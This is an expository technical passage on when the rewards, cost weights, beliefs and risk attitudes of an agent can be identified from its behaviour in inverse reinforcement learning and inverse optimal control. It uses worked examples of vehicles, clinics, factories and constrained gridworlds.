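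Zhang and Ringh contrast their long-run setting with finite horizons, where earlier work did recover the cost. Yu and Ni (2026), in *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation*, show what this recovery requires when the analyst doesn't know A and B either. Their agent controls a system until a fixed time T and then pays a final cost xᵀHx. Its gain K(t) can change as T approaches, because late effort has less time to pay off. They define three indices, each of which has to be positive:

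- State richness. The recordings must start from states varied enough to reveal K(t) at every moment.
- Gain variation. The observed motion depends on A - BK(t), so a constant gain cannot separate A from B. In a system with one state variable, a value of -1 at a gain of 2 fits A = 1 and B = 1, but also A = 0 and B = 0.5. If the value is -0.5 when the gain is 1.5, only the first pair fits.
- Cost sensitivity. Any change in the normalised cost weights must violate the conditions for an optimum by a measurable amount.

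When all three indices are positive, the recordings determine the dynamics and every cost weight, provided that H is a known multiple of Q. If H is not known to be a multiple of Q in this way, any system with fewer controls than state variables has the same ambiguity as the cart, at least if Q puts a positive cost on every non-zero state. For the cart, the analyst could add 2τ·position·speed to the running cost and subtract τ·position² from the final cost, where τ is a small negative number. The total would change only by a constant that depends on the starting position. A finite horizon therefore helps only if the analyst also knows something about the final cost. Yu and Ni also prove error bounds that worsen rapidly as any index approaches zero, a problem similar to the one in the example of the two nearly identical roads.

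### Reward shaping

The cart's extra terms are an example of potential shaping, which Andrew Ng and colleagues described in 1999. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, state it for any Markov decision process. The analyst picks a potential Υ, an arbitrary number for each state, and replaces the reward r for moving from state s to state s′ with

r + γΥ(s′) - Υ(s),

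where γ is the discount factor. Along any path, each potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Everything cancels except the potential of the starting state, which the agent cannot change.

Suppose a factory worker with a discount factor of 0.9 moves between a safe area and a hazardous one. Assigning a potential of -10 to the hazardous area and 0 to the safe one adds a penalty of 9 to her reward for entering the hazardous area, a bonus of 1 for each further period there, and a bonus of 10 for leaving. If she enters, stays one more period and then leaves, the discounted total of these terms is -9 + 0.9 + 8.1 = 0. The total is also zero for every other visit, so an analyst cannot tell from her behaviour whether her reward includes these terms. An analyst who looks only at the penalty for entering could therefore infer either 9 or 0 from the same behaviour.

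For an agent that follows a softmax model, Cao and colleagues prove that this is the only ambiguity in a single known environment. If the agent takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s), then for any function v of the state, the reward

f(s, a) = β·log π(a|s) + v(s) - γ·Σ T(s′|s, a)v(s′)

explains its behaviour perfectly. T gives the probability of each next state, and β is the noise parameter. The function v turns out to be the agent's value function, the total it expects from each state onwards. Observing the choices reveals nothing about v. On a grid of 25 cells with five possible moves, there are 125 unknown rewards. The choice probabilities in each cell have to sum to one, so they provide only 100 independent numbers, and 25 rewards' worth of freedom remains.

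The driver with three routes to work had unique weights only because the analyst allowed just two features, minutes and crossings, and left out a bonus for leaving a dangerous area. A short list of features usually hides other weights that would fit the same choices, without ruling them out.

### What a second environment adds

Shaping terms cancel only for one discount factor and one set of dynamics. Suppose a second worker has the same rewards as the first but a discount factor of 0.5. If the rewards include the shaping terms, a short visit to the hazardous area adds -9 + 0.5 × 10 = -4 to her total. She would then avoid the area more than she would without those terms, so her behaviour shows which reward is right.

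Cao and colleagues prove that two such observations determine the reward up to an added constant if the environments are "value-distinguishing". This means that whenever two functions w and w̃ satisfy

w(s) - γ·Σ T(s′|s, a)w(s′) = w̃(s) - γ̃·Σ T̃(s′|s, a)w̃(s′)

for every state and action, at least one of them is constant. The tildes mark the second environment. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts this more simply: the method fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second can produce the same shaped reward. The proof takes β as known. If it isn't, the scale of the reward also remains open.

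Observing an agent under different discount factors is not always enough to reveal its preferences. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) derives the extra condition that the dynamics must meet. If a ferry alternates between two ports whatever its captain does, her dislike of one port never affects her choices, so observing her at different levels of patience cannot reveal it. The analyst has to observe her in a job where she can choose the port.

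It is also hard to find two people who differ in patience and in nothing else that matters. Watching one agent in two environments is more realistic, though it assumes that the agent's rewards don't change between them.

A deadline can substitute for a second environment. An agent with nine steps left plans differently from the same agent with two steps left, which helps separate immediate rewards from the value of future states. Cao and colleagues prove that one environment can be enough if the rewards stay the same over time, the analyst knows the reward at the end, and the agent can reach a sufficient variety of states. For example, suppose the agent starts in the corner of a five-by-five grid where every move succeeds and it may stay in place. The farthest cell is eight moves away, and a horizon of nine steps is enough. The time-varying gain in linear-quadratic control helps for a similar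 reason.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) proves that an analyst who can freely choose each environment's dynamics can recover the reward as fully as is theoretically possible, in a number of experiments that grows only logarithmically. When the analyst must choose from a fixed list of environments, picking the most informative one each time is close to the best strategy. Real experiments rarely let the analyst design environments freely, and Cao and colleagues warn that environments that are too similar make the equations unstable, so small errors in the estimated choice probabilities become large errors in the reward.

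### Beliefs and weights

An agent that is indifferent between treating and not treating a patient with a 20% probability of illness seems to have a cost ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. That calculation assumes the agent knows the probability. If it instead believes the probability is 40%, the ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

Observing more choices may not reveal an agent's risk weights. For example, a softmax agent with β = 1 and accurate beliefs might give false positives a weight of 1 and false negatives a weight of 4. Its log-odds of treating a patient whose probability of disease is p are 4p - (1-p) = 5p - 1. A second softmax agent with the same β has weights of 1 and 1.5 but believes every probability is twice its true value. Its log-odds are 1.5 × 2p - (1-2p), which is also 5p - 1. The two agents are equally likely to treat a patient at every true probability up to 0.5, so more cases in that range would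 not distinguish them.

The second agent can't double probabilities above 0.5, because its belief cannot exceed 1. Its log-odds stop at 1.5, while those of the accurate agent rise to 4. However, this rules out only exact doubling. An agent with costs of 2 and 4 that believes the probability is (5p + 1)/6 matches the accurate agent for every p from 0 to 1. It believes that even a perfectly healthy patient has a one in six chance of being ill.

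The analyst therefore needs separate evidence about the agent's beliefs. She can ask the agent for its probabilities, as Yamin and colleagues did with language models, but this helps only if the answers match the beliefs it acts on. She can also tell the agent the true probabilities and see whether its choices change, but the agent has to believe them.

The confusion matters because the remedies differ. An agent with a ratio of 1.5 that believes illness is twice as likely as it really is may look suitably cautious. If a developer corrects its beliefs, it will treat only patients whose probability of illness is above 40%, and it will miss illnesses it used to catch only because it overestimated that probability.

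### Attitudes to risk

Even an agent with accurate beliefs may not weigh outcomes in proportion to their probabilities. Its risk attitude is how it treats uncertainty itself, as distinct from how bad it considers each outcome. Suppose someone refuses a sure gain because it carries a 1% chance of harm. If she weighs the harm by its probability, she must consider it at least 100 times as bad as the gain is good. If she treats the 1% chance as though it were 5%, 20 times as bad is enough. The difference matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing the harm.

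A common model of an agent's attitude to risk is conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst share of outcomes. An agent that considers only the worst fifth of outcomes multiplies the probability of a rare harm by five. If the harm is a loss of 20 and has probability p, its CVaR is 20p/0.2 = 100p, as long as p is at most 20%. An agent that minimises expected loss and values the harm at a loss of 100 also gets 100p. The two agents agree about every offer where the probability of harm is at most 20%, so we cannot distinguish them from records of rare accidents.

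The two agents disagree about more likely harms. When the chance of harm is 50%, the worst fifth of outcomes consists entirely of harm, so the first agent's CVaR is 20, while the second agent's expected cost is 50. If both consider a gain of 30 with that chance of harm, the first accepts and the second refuses. This test is easy to run with small sums of money but usually unethical with injuries. The analyst could use a milder harm instead if she is willing to assume that the agent's attitude carries over to injuries.

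### The driving study

In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods* (2017), Singh, Lacotte and colleagues inferred cost weights and risk attitudes together. They extended work that Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues published the same year, which used a simpler driving game. They assumed that people use a coherent risk measure, a family that includes expected cost and CVaR. Coherent risk measures satisfy four axioms, one of which is that the risk of two costs combined is never greater than the sum of their separate risks.

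A theorem about this family makes the inference manageable. Every coherent risk measure equals the worst expected cost over some set of probability distributions:

ρ(Z) = max E_q[Z], with the maximum over all q in the set.

If the set of distributions contains only the true one, the agent minimises ordinary expected cost. If it contains every possible distribution, the agent considers only the worst outcome. For CVaR over the worst fifth, the set contains every distribution that gives no outcome more than five times its true probability. The analyst looks for the set and the cost weights that make the agent's choices most likely.

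Ten people in a driving simulator followed another car as closely as they could without hitting it. Every 1.5 seconds the leading car performed one of four manoeuvres at random, including braking and accelerating. After each person had practised for a minute, Singh and colleagues fitted their model to one minute of that person's driving and tested it on another. The model had six features, including the distance to the leading car, the difference in speed and the smoothness of the driving. They compared it with a risk-neutral version that used the true probabilities of the manoeuvres.

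The risk-sensitive model predicted the following distance better for all ten drivers. Its average error was 2.6% to 22% smaller, with the largest gains for the drivers who seemed most averse to risk or uncertainty. For one driver, who stayed about six car lengths behind, the inferred probability of braking ranged from roughly 50% to 85%, although the true figure was 30%.

For another driver, an analyst who assumed risk neutrality would have overstated the relative concern about getting too close almost sevenfold. The risk-neutral model weighted getting too close 0.81 times as heavily as falling behind. When the model included a risk attitude, the figure fell to 0.12, and the error in the predicted distance was 13% smaller.

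For the cautious driver, by contrast, the weights on falling behind, relative speed and smoothness differed by less than 10% between the two models. The weight on getting too close was half as large in the risk-neutral fit, so that fit did not explain the driver's caution as a greater concern about closeness. Singh and colleagues conclude that adjusting the cost weights cannot fully replace a risk attitude. This is a reasonable reading of the prediction errors, although different features might have narrowed the gap between the two models' errors.

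The study cannot separate drivers' attitudes to risk from their beliefs about probability, because the researchers did not tell them how likely each manoeuvre was. The cautious driver may have thought that the leading car would brake more than half the time. Telling drivers the probabilities in a repeat experiment would help settle this. Singh and colleagues attribute some of their model's errors to overfitting and suggest that it needed more than a minute of data.

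### Learning an attitude when the costs are known

The separation is easier in finance, where the analyst knows the size of every loss. *Inverse Optimization of Convex Risk Functions* recovers a whole risk function from an investor's past decisions, the constraints on those decisions, and the investor's answers about which of two random losses they prefer. The method doesn't assume a formula for the function, but it does assume some general properties, such as that larger losses are never less risky and that only the probabilities of the losses matter. It is tractable whenever the investor's own optimization problem is.

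Liu, Liu and Wei (2026), in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a broader class that includes attitudes outside the coherent family. A distortion function h converts the probability of losing at least a given amount into a decision weight. For non-negative losses, the risk of X is

ρ(X) = ∫ h(P(X ≥ x)) dx.

A harm that costs 20 and has a 1% probability has a risk of 20 × h(0.01), where h is the person's distortion function. For someone who treats 1% as 5%, h(0.01) = 0.05. For any two distortion functions that are not multiples of each other, there is provably a pair of gambles that the two functions rank in opposite ways. An algorithm can therefore ask the person to choose between a series of such pairs and update the probability of each candidate function after every answer, allowing for mistakes. The error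 falls roughly exponentially with the number of questions, but the candidates must come from a finite list, such as the risk profiles an investment adviser uses.

A utility function can also represent a risk attitude. In *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, Lazzati and Metelli (2024) assume that the analyst knows the reward, and that the agent maximises the average of U(total reward) for some unknown increasing function U. The agent is risk-neutral if U is a straight line and risk-averse if U flattens as the total rises. When outcomes are certain, U doesn't affect the agent's choices, because a larger total is always better. This suggests learning the reward from choices with certain outcomes and the risk attitude from choices with uncertain ones.

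An agent of this kind may take what it has already earned into account. Suppose a player can choose €50 for certain or an even chance of €150 or nothing. If U is the square root, a player with no winnings takes the €50, while one who already has €1,000 gambles. An analyst who ignored the winnings would see inconsistent choices and attribute them to noise. In a small experiment with 15 members of their laboratory, Lazzati and Metelli found that ten made decisions that depended on the reward they had accumulated. Colleagues' answers to questions about one artificial problem are weak evidence about people in general, but most inverse reinforcement learning cannot represent this pattern.

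Many utility functions generally fit an agent's demonstrations in a single environment. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two such functions can lead to entirely different behaviour once the rewards or the dynamics change. Observing the agent's optimal behaviour in every possible environment would determine its utility function uniquely, but this result doesn't establish how many environments are enough. Lazzati and Metelli leave the harder problem of learning the reward and the utility together for future work.

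*Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning* (Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal, 2023) treats both the cost of each outcome and the agent's risk attitude as unknown. The analyst designs a series of environments, and the agent shows its best action in each. If the true combination of costs and risk attitude is on a finite list of candidates, the analyst eventually finds it, even with randomly designed environments. In simulations, carefully designed environments identified it much faster. For the person who refused the gain of 1, the list might contain a cost of 100 with a neutral attitude and a cost of 20 with a focus on the worst fifth of outcomes. The person's response to the offer with the 50% chance of harm would then distinguish the two. Cheng and colleagues say it is largely unresolved whether coherent risk measures can be identified without such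 a list.

### Goals and errors

All these methods assume that the agent pursues its goals reasonably well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. The analyst sees only the policy π = p(R).

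Any reward is then compatible with any behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward. The vehicle that drives at 0.3 may be good at avoiding delay and danger, with a risk weight of 0.7. Or its reward may increase with delay and danger, with the same weights, and its planning may be so bad that it always picks the speed with the lowest reward. Testing it on ice would not help, since both versions would slow to 0.125. This ambiguity can remain even after the vehicle has been observed in every environment, unlike the ambiguity from reward shaping.

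A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. They show that three absurd explanations are always close to the simplest:

- The agent wants nothing, and its planner produces π regardless of the reward.
- The agent gets a reward for doing exactly what π prescribes, and its planner always takes the most rewarding action.
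- The agent gets a penalty for doing exactly what π prescribes, and its planner always takes the least rewarding action.

Any program that describes a planner and a reward can also compute the policy, by applying the planner to the reward. A few more instructions turn that policy into any of the three explanations, so none of the three can be much longer than the simplest explanation. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward also takes only a few instructions, so simplicity barely distinguishes a person's real goals from their exact opposites.

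Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but don't prove, that a sensible explanation is probably more complex than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each of a person's biases is and when each one operates. The results depend on the programming language too. An artificial language could give the correct explanation the shortest code, but choosing that language would require already knowing which explanation is correct. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the problem.

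A game of poker shows how the same decision can fit different goals and beliefs. Alice has a full house, and only one unlikely hand would beat her, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls. She may want to win money and have worked out the odds from the cards. Or she may want Bob to win, because she hopes to charm him, and have taken his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Inspecting her decision procedure might show which explanation is right, but only to someone who already knew what its parts represented.

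People nevertheless judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about which goals are likely and which decisions are reasonable, and that people cannot have learned all of these assumptions from observation. They call these normative assumptions, and hope that a small number of them, combined with enough data, will be enough to infer a person's goals. The softmax model already assumes that worse actions are less probable, which rules out the vehicle that always picks the worst speed.

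This reply works well against absurd explanations, which few people would believe of a real driver or doctor, but less well against plausible ones. A doctor with a cost ratio of 4 and accurate beliefs and one with a ratio of 1.5 who overestimates the probability of illness are both sensible, so a general assumption of competence does not favour either. To choose between them, the analyst needs a much more specific assumption, such as that the doctor acts on the probabilities she reports. Unlike general competence, that assumption could easily be false.

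## When the agent is at a limit and when it is not

The ambiguities in beliefs, risk attitudes and goals arise even when the agent can do whatever it likes. Limits on the agent's choices add another ambiguity. An analyst who can change the limits or the circumstances can often remove it.

### A vehicle under a speed cap

Suppose a cap limits the vehicle's speed to 0.25, and an observer sees it drive at exactly 0.25. As with the earlier speed limit of 0.3, the stationarity condition gives the cap's multiplier, here λ = 0.75 - w, where w is the risk weight. The multiplier cannot be negative, so any w from 0 to 0.75 fits the observation. Without the cap, a vehicle with w = 0 would drive at 1, and one with w = 0.75 would still drive at 0.25. Under the cap, both drive at 0.25, so observing more trips under the same cap would not distinguish them.

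If the cap rises to 0.5 and the vehicle then drives at 0.3, the cap is slack and its multiplier is zero. That leaves w as the only unknown, and solving for it gives 0.7. The multiplier under the old cap must therefore have been 0.05, which means the old cap barely constrained the vehicle.

The choice of 0.3 fixes the weight because the vehicle could have gone faster or slower and did neither. At the cap of 0.25 it could only have slowed down, so its choice shows only that it didn't want to, which means its weight is at most 0.75. If a motorway requires a speed of at least 0.4, the same vehicle drives at 0.4, which shows that its weight is at least 0.6. Together, these two choices narrow the range to between 0.6 and 0.75, even though the vehicle was at a limit both times.

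Yu and Wang give a test that works for any number of weights. The analyst differentiates the predicted behaviour with respect to the weights. If every small change in the weights alters the behaviour at a non-zero rate, no other weights close to the true ones can produce the same behaviour. For example, raising w by 0.01 lowers the vehicle's speed by 0.01 when the vehicle is below its speed cap, but has no effect when the cap limits its speed.

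### Limits that bind for part of the time

An agent that acts over time may be at a limit for only part of the recording. Molloy, Ford and Perez (2020), in *Online Inverse Optimal Control for Control-Constrained Discrete-Time Systems*, show how to infer the weights from the rest. Each step at which the controls are strictly inside their limits gives equations that are linear in the weights. Steps at a limit give no such equations, but the analyst cannot delete them. The equations from the other steps also contain the multipliers of the dynamics, which measure how the current state affects future costs and keep changing while the controls are at their limits. The method updates the multipliers at every step, so it can combine equations from before and after the period at the limits.

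The method was tested on a simulated aircraft whose controller adjusts its pitch with two control surfaces, each limited to 0.09 radians. The objective had five weights, one of which was fixed to set the scale. The other four weights and the starting values of three multipliers were unknown, so the weights are unique once the equations reach a rank of seven. Further data can never lower the rank. The limits were active from step 6 to step 33, and the method recovered all the weights from step 35 onwards.

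When Molloy and colleagues reduced the limit from 0.11 to 0.07 radians, the time spent at the limits rose from 19 steps to 40, and the weights took longer to recover. A cruder method that started afresh after the last step at a limit always took even longer. These simulations had no noise, and noise would make it harder to tell which steps were at a limit. An aircraft already in steady flight also gives too few independent equations, even if no limit is active.

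### Slack limits, zero weights and unvarying choices

A limit affects what an analyst can conclude in three cases besides that of an active constraint: when the constraint is slack, when the estimated weight is zero, and when the agent always acts the same way.

When a constraint is slack, an agent's behaviour doesn't reveal what it would sacrifice to respect that constraint. A vehicle that drives at 0.3 under a cap of 0.5 might refuse to break the cap under any circumstances, or might break it to save a second. The vehicle gives up nothing by obeying the cap in either case, so the cap's multiplier of zero is not evidence that the vehicle cares little about the rule.

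The same problem affects estimates of where a limit lies. *Efficient Learning of Decision-Making Models* (Gupta and Zhang, 2022) simulates a factory that buys electricity and keeps a minimum stock of its product. In one case the true minimum was 40, but the factory's other constraints never let the stock fall below 50. The method estimated a minimum of 50 in all five runs, although the data showed only that the minimum was no higher than 50.

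*Constrained Inverse Optimal Control with Application to a Human Manipulation Task* partly guards against mistaking the farthest point a person happened to reach for a point she could not pass. It constructs candidate limits so that the recorded movement always touches some of them, and accepts a candidate as a constraint only if its multiplier is not zero.

An estimated weight of zero reflects a limit on the weights rather than on the actions. Suppose a vehicle gives delay a weight of 1, harm to passengers a weight of 1, and harm to pedestrians a weight of 0.05. On a road without pedestrians, it drives at a speed of 0.5. On a road where the harm to pedestrians is twice the harm to passengers, it slows to 0.476, but a poor sensor records 0.51. The two readings fit exactly only if the pedestrian weight is about -0.02, which would mean the vehicle slightly prefers to harm pedestrians. If the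 analyst requires non-negative weights, inverse KKT returns zero for pedestrians and lowers the passenger weight to 0.98 to reduce the misfit.

If weights are restricted to be non-negative, an estimated weight of zero on pedestrian risk means that the best fit without the restriction was zero or negative. The vehicle may still give pedestrian risk a small positive weight that noise in the data has hidden. The analyst can refit without the restriction to see how far below zero the estimate falls. A value of -0.02 suggests noise, while -2 suggests that the list of features is wrong or that the vehicle seeks the harm. The ordinary bootstrap is also unreliable when an estimate is at such a limit.

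When an agent always acts alike, the fitted ratio can run to an extreme. Gupta and Zhang's factory can buy electricity in advance under a contract, or later on a spot market that is usually cheaper but less predictable. It minimises its expected cost plus a risk-aversion weight times its CVaR, here the average cost in the worst tenth of outcomes. The method estimated this weight from five simulated decisions at a time, using five different sets of decisions:

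| True weight | Estimates from the five sets |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.099 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 1.965 to 1.99 |
| 7 | 5.36, 5.52, 6.98, 19.52, 23.28 |

Above a risk weight of about 5, the factory buys all its electricity under the contract. Its spot-market purchases cannot fall below zero, so greater risk aversion has no further effect. Gupta and Zhang note that all the fitted values predict the same decisions as the true one, including for price scenarios the method had not seen. But anyone who read the estimate of 23.28 as a measurement of the factory's risk aversion would overstate it more than threefold.

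If a doctor refers all 100 patients in a sample and the least ill has a 5% chance of an emergency, her cost ratio is at least 19, but the sample sets no upper bound. As with other perfectly consistent agents, the softmax likelihood has no maximum, so the reported ratio depends on where the software stops. Language models that almost always defer cause a similar problem. In these cases, the analyst should report the bound instead of the fitted value.

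### Corners, edges and interiors in linear problems

The vehicle's interior choice was informative because its objective is curved, with each extra unit of speed adding more danger than the one before. The pattern is different in a linear problem, where each unit of a feature is worth the same no matter how much of it there is.

Suppose a clinic divides up to 10 hours of nursing time between screening and follow-up calls, with at most 6 hours for screening and 8 for calls. Each hour of screening prevents one missed illness and each hour of calls prevents one complication. The clinic maximises

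a·(hours of screening) + b·(hours of calls),

where a and b are its weights on the two harms. If it chooses 6 hours of screening and 4 of calls, two limits are active: the 6 hours for screening and the 10 hours in total. With multipliers λ₁ and λ₂ for these limits, stationarity gives a = λ₁ + λ₂ and b = λ₂. Both multipliers are zero or more, so every pair with a ≥ b ≥ 0 fits. On a graph of a against b, these pairs form a wedge that starts at the origin, called a cone.

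The clinic's plan is at a corner of the set of possible plans. Ahmadi and colleagues prove that the weights making a corner optimal always form a cone of full dimension, meaning they can vary a little in every direction. The cone depends only on the corner, so seeing the clinic choose the same plan every week for a year does not narrow it.

If the clinic had chosen 4 hours of screening and 6 of calls, only the limit on total time would be active. Then a and b would have to be equal, so we would know their ratio exactly. This plan lies on an edge of the set, where the clinic could swap an hour of one activity for an hour of the other and would be indifferent.

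A plan of 4 hours of each activity leaves 2 hours unused, and no limit is active. Both multipliers are zero, so both weights must be zero. *On the Complexity of Inverse Mixed Integer Linear Optimization* (2021) states the general rule that, when the set of possible plans has full dimension, only the zero objective makes an interior point optimal. If the analyst excludes all-zero weights, as every normalisation does, the problem has no solution. Chan and colleagues stress that this happens however close the point is to the boundary, so a small recording error can cause it.

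One remedy is to move the recorded plan to the nearest point on the boundary and use the weights that fit there. Near a corner, a small change in the recorded hours can change those weights greatly. If the recorded plan has 5.9 hours of screening and 4 hours of calls, the nearest limit is the total of 10 hours, which makes the weights equal. If it has three minutes less of calls, or 3.95 hours, the nearest limit is the 6 hours for screening, which gives calls no weight.

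The analyst's starting guess also creates false precision. Many inverse methods choose, from all the weights that fit, those closest to this guess. For the plan with 6 hours of screening and 4 of calls, these methods return a ratio of 3 to 1 if the analyst guesses that screening matters three times as much as calls, and 10 to 1 if the analyst guesses ten times as much.

Elhedhli and Okur (2025), in *Inverse Mixed Integer Optimization*, study choices that must be whole numbers, such as how many ambulances to station in a town. The best whole-number plan often lies inside the region that fractional plans could reach, so exact linear methods fail on it even when it is recorded without error. Elhedhli and Okur instead look for weights that make the plan nearly optimal. At least one of their two models found weights that put the plan within 1% of the optimum in 95% of 177 test problems, and within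 0.001% in 68%.

### Every reward that fits a constrained agent

For agents that act over time, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the whole identified set. They represent behaviour by its occupancy measure μ, where μ(s, a) is the share of time the agent spends in state s taking action a, with later steps counting for less. The agent maximises

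Σ μ(s, a)·r(s, a) - f(μ),

while keeping one or more average costs within their budgets. Here r is the reward and f is a convex function that controls how varied the behaviour is. For a softmax agent, f is minus β times the average entropy of its choices, so the agent gains something from spreading its choices out.

Their theorem states that, when f is differentiable, μ is optimal for a reward r exactly when

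r = ∇f(μ) + u + c + e.

The four terms are:

- ∇f(μ), the slope of f at the observed behaviour. For a softmax agent this is β·log π(a|s), apart from a constant if there is only one state, so the analyst can compute it from the choice frequencies.
- u, any potential shaping term.
- c, the cost function of each active constraint times any number that is zero or more. These numbers are the Lagrange multipliers, and slack constraints contribute nothing.
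- e, which is zero for every action the agent takes and can be zero or any negative number for an action it never takes. Making an untaken action worse gives the agent no reason to change.

The theorem requires some policy to satisfy the constraints with some margin. Cao and colleagues proved that without active constraints, only the first two terms apply to a softmax agent, because it takes every action at least occasionally. An active constraint adds the third term, which introduces a range of rewards that shaping cannot produce.

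Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour illustrate the theorem with a softmax agent that has one state, β = 1, and two actions with rewards of 0 and 2. Without a constraint, the agent would take the better action 88% of the time, but a constraint limits it to 75%. An analyst who ignores the constraint would use the log-odds to infer a reward gap of log(0.75/0.25) = log 3 ≈ 1.10. The true gap is 2, and the constraint's multiplier accounts for the other 0.90. The analyst cannot determine the multiplier from behaviour alone, so any reward gap of 1.10 or more fits the observed behaviour.

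An analyst who ignores the constraint therefore finds only the smallest gap compatible with the behaviour. If the better action is also the dangerous one, the effect of the constraint looks like a dislike of danger. The estimate of 1.10 predicts the agent's choices perfectly while the constraint is in place. If the constraint is removed, the estimate still predicts 75%, but the agent moves to 88%.

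The fourth term matters for agents that are not softmax. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the entropy with f(μ) = (μ₁² + μ₂²)/2, where μ₁ and μ₂ are the shares of the two actions, and remove the constraint. The agent then takes the better action every time. Any reward gap of 1 or more would produce this behaviour, because the share of the worse action cannot fall below zero. Softmax gives a single answer in an unconstrained problem partly because, under softmax, no action's share ever reaches zero.

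### When a short list of features is enough

An analyst can still recover the reward exactly if she restricts its form. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, Φw, where each column of the table Φ lists one feature's value for every state and action. Let Ξ be a second table whose columns are the basic shaping terms and the constraint costs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that for softmax agents and some similar ones, the true reward is the only one that fits if

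rank[Φ, Ξ] = rank Φ + rank Ξ.

No combination of features may match a combination of shaping terms and constraint costs. The analyst can check this before collecting data if she knows the dynamics and the constraints. The condition is sufficient but not necessary.

For example, a softmax courier with β = 1 can stay at home, make one delivery by a back road, or make two by the motorway. Each delivery is worth 1 to her, and she may use the motorway on at most half of all days. She uses it on 50% of days, takes the back road on 36.6% and stays at home on 13.4%. The log-odds of the back road against staying at home are log(36.6/13.4) = 1.00, which is the value of one delivery. The motorway allows two deliveries, so it must be worth 2, even though its own frequency is at the limit.

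The rank condition holds here because deliveries also affect a choice that the constraint does not restrict. An analyst who ignored the constraint and compared only the motorway with staying at home would infer a value of 0.66 per delivery. If she instead gave each road a separate reward, the rank condition would fail, because she could not distinguish a larger reward for the motorway from a larger multiplier.

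### Using the reward under new limits

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also ask when a learned reward will predict behaviour in new conditions. Their transfer theorem covers all dynamics close to the original ones and all budgets for the constraints. Under the same assumptions about f, every reward that fits the data gives the right behaviour in all these conditions if and only if each differs from the true reward only by a constant. This requirement is never met if the analyst does not restrict the reward and there is more than one state.

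The two-action agent shows why different budgets matter. Gaps of 2 and 5 both produce 75% under the constraint, but 88% and 99% without it. The theorem's standard is demanding because it covers every budget and every small change in the dynamics. An analyst who only needs predictions for one new setting may not need to meet it.

The experiments testing these results used a gridworld with 36 cells and four moves, each of which succeeded 90% of the time and otherwise sent the agent to a random neighbouring cell. Two cells had a reward of 0.5 and the rest had none. The agent could spend at most 2% of its discounted time in each of two constrained rectangular areas. The rank condition held for a list of features covering only the 20 cells on the edge of the grid, but not for one covering all 36.

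For each list, the researchers learned one reward with the constraints in the model and one without them, using the expert's exact behaviour rather than a sample. They then solved the forward problem with each reward, first under the original constraints and then with the constraints lifted. The behaviour error is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted occupancy measures, and is at most 2. The shortfall is how much worse the predicted behaviour scores on the expert's true objective.

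| Method and features | Behaviour error, original limits | Shortfall, original limits | Behaviour error, limits lifted | Shortfall, limits lifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints modelled, 20 cells | 0.0000000096 | 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.00000013 | 9.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Constraints modelled, 36 cells | 0.0000017 | 2.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.021 | 0.0017 |
| Constraints ignored, 20 cells | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
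| Constraints ignored, 36 cells | 0.0093 | 0.010 | 0.28 | 0.59 |

Modelling the constraints made far more difference than satisfying the rank condition. When the method modelled the constraints, even the longer list of features gave a behaviour error of only 0.021 after the constraints were lifted. When the method ignored them, the longer list did better than the shorter one under the original constraints but worse once they were lifted. The extra features let the method imitate the constraints by assigning low rewards to the restricted areas, and those low rewards remained after the constraints were lifted. A good fit under the original constraints therefore did not indicate which reward would transfer.

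A further experiment varied the sample from 10 to 10,000 demonstrations. The error in the learned policy fell towards zero as the sample grew when the method modelled the constraints, but stayed large when it ignored them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove how many demonstrations are enough. With 36 features no larger than 1, and weights whose absolute values sum to at most 1, about 23,000 sufficiently long demonstrations bring the agent's average score within 0.1 of the expert's with 95% confidence. This guarantee applies only to behaviour under the original constraints. The learned weights may still be wrong, since the two-action agent shows that wrong weights can produce perfect behaviour.

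### Moving the agent off its limits

Raising the limit is the most direct way to turn a range into a single weight, as it did for the vehicle at 0.3, but it is a poor option when the limit prevents accidents. The observer can often keep the limit and change the stakes so that the agent chooses to stay below it. If the vehicle capped at 0.25 drives on ice, where danger triples, it slows to 0.125. The cap no longer restricts its speed, so the observer recovers the weight of 0.7 without letting the vehicle go faster.

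This works only if the change is large enough. Without the cap, a vehicle with a weight of 0.2 would drive at 0.57 on ice, which is above the cap, so it stays at the cap. The icy trip still lowers the upper bound on its weight from 0.75 to 0.5, and a more dangerous road would lower the bound further.

If an agent always makes the same choice, the analyst has to vary the cases it faces until it sometimes chooses differently. The analyst needs to see how the doctor who referred everyone handles patients with less than a 5% chance of an emergency, and how the factory buys in price scenarios where the spot market is cheap or predictable enough to attract some of its purchases. Repeating the original cases would not narrow the range of risk weights that fit the behaviour.

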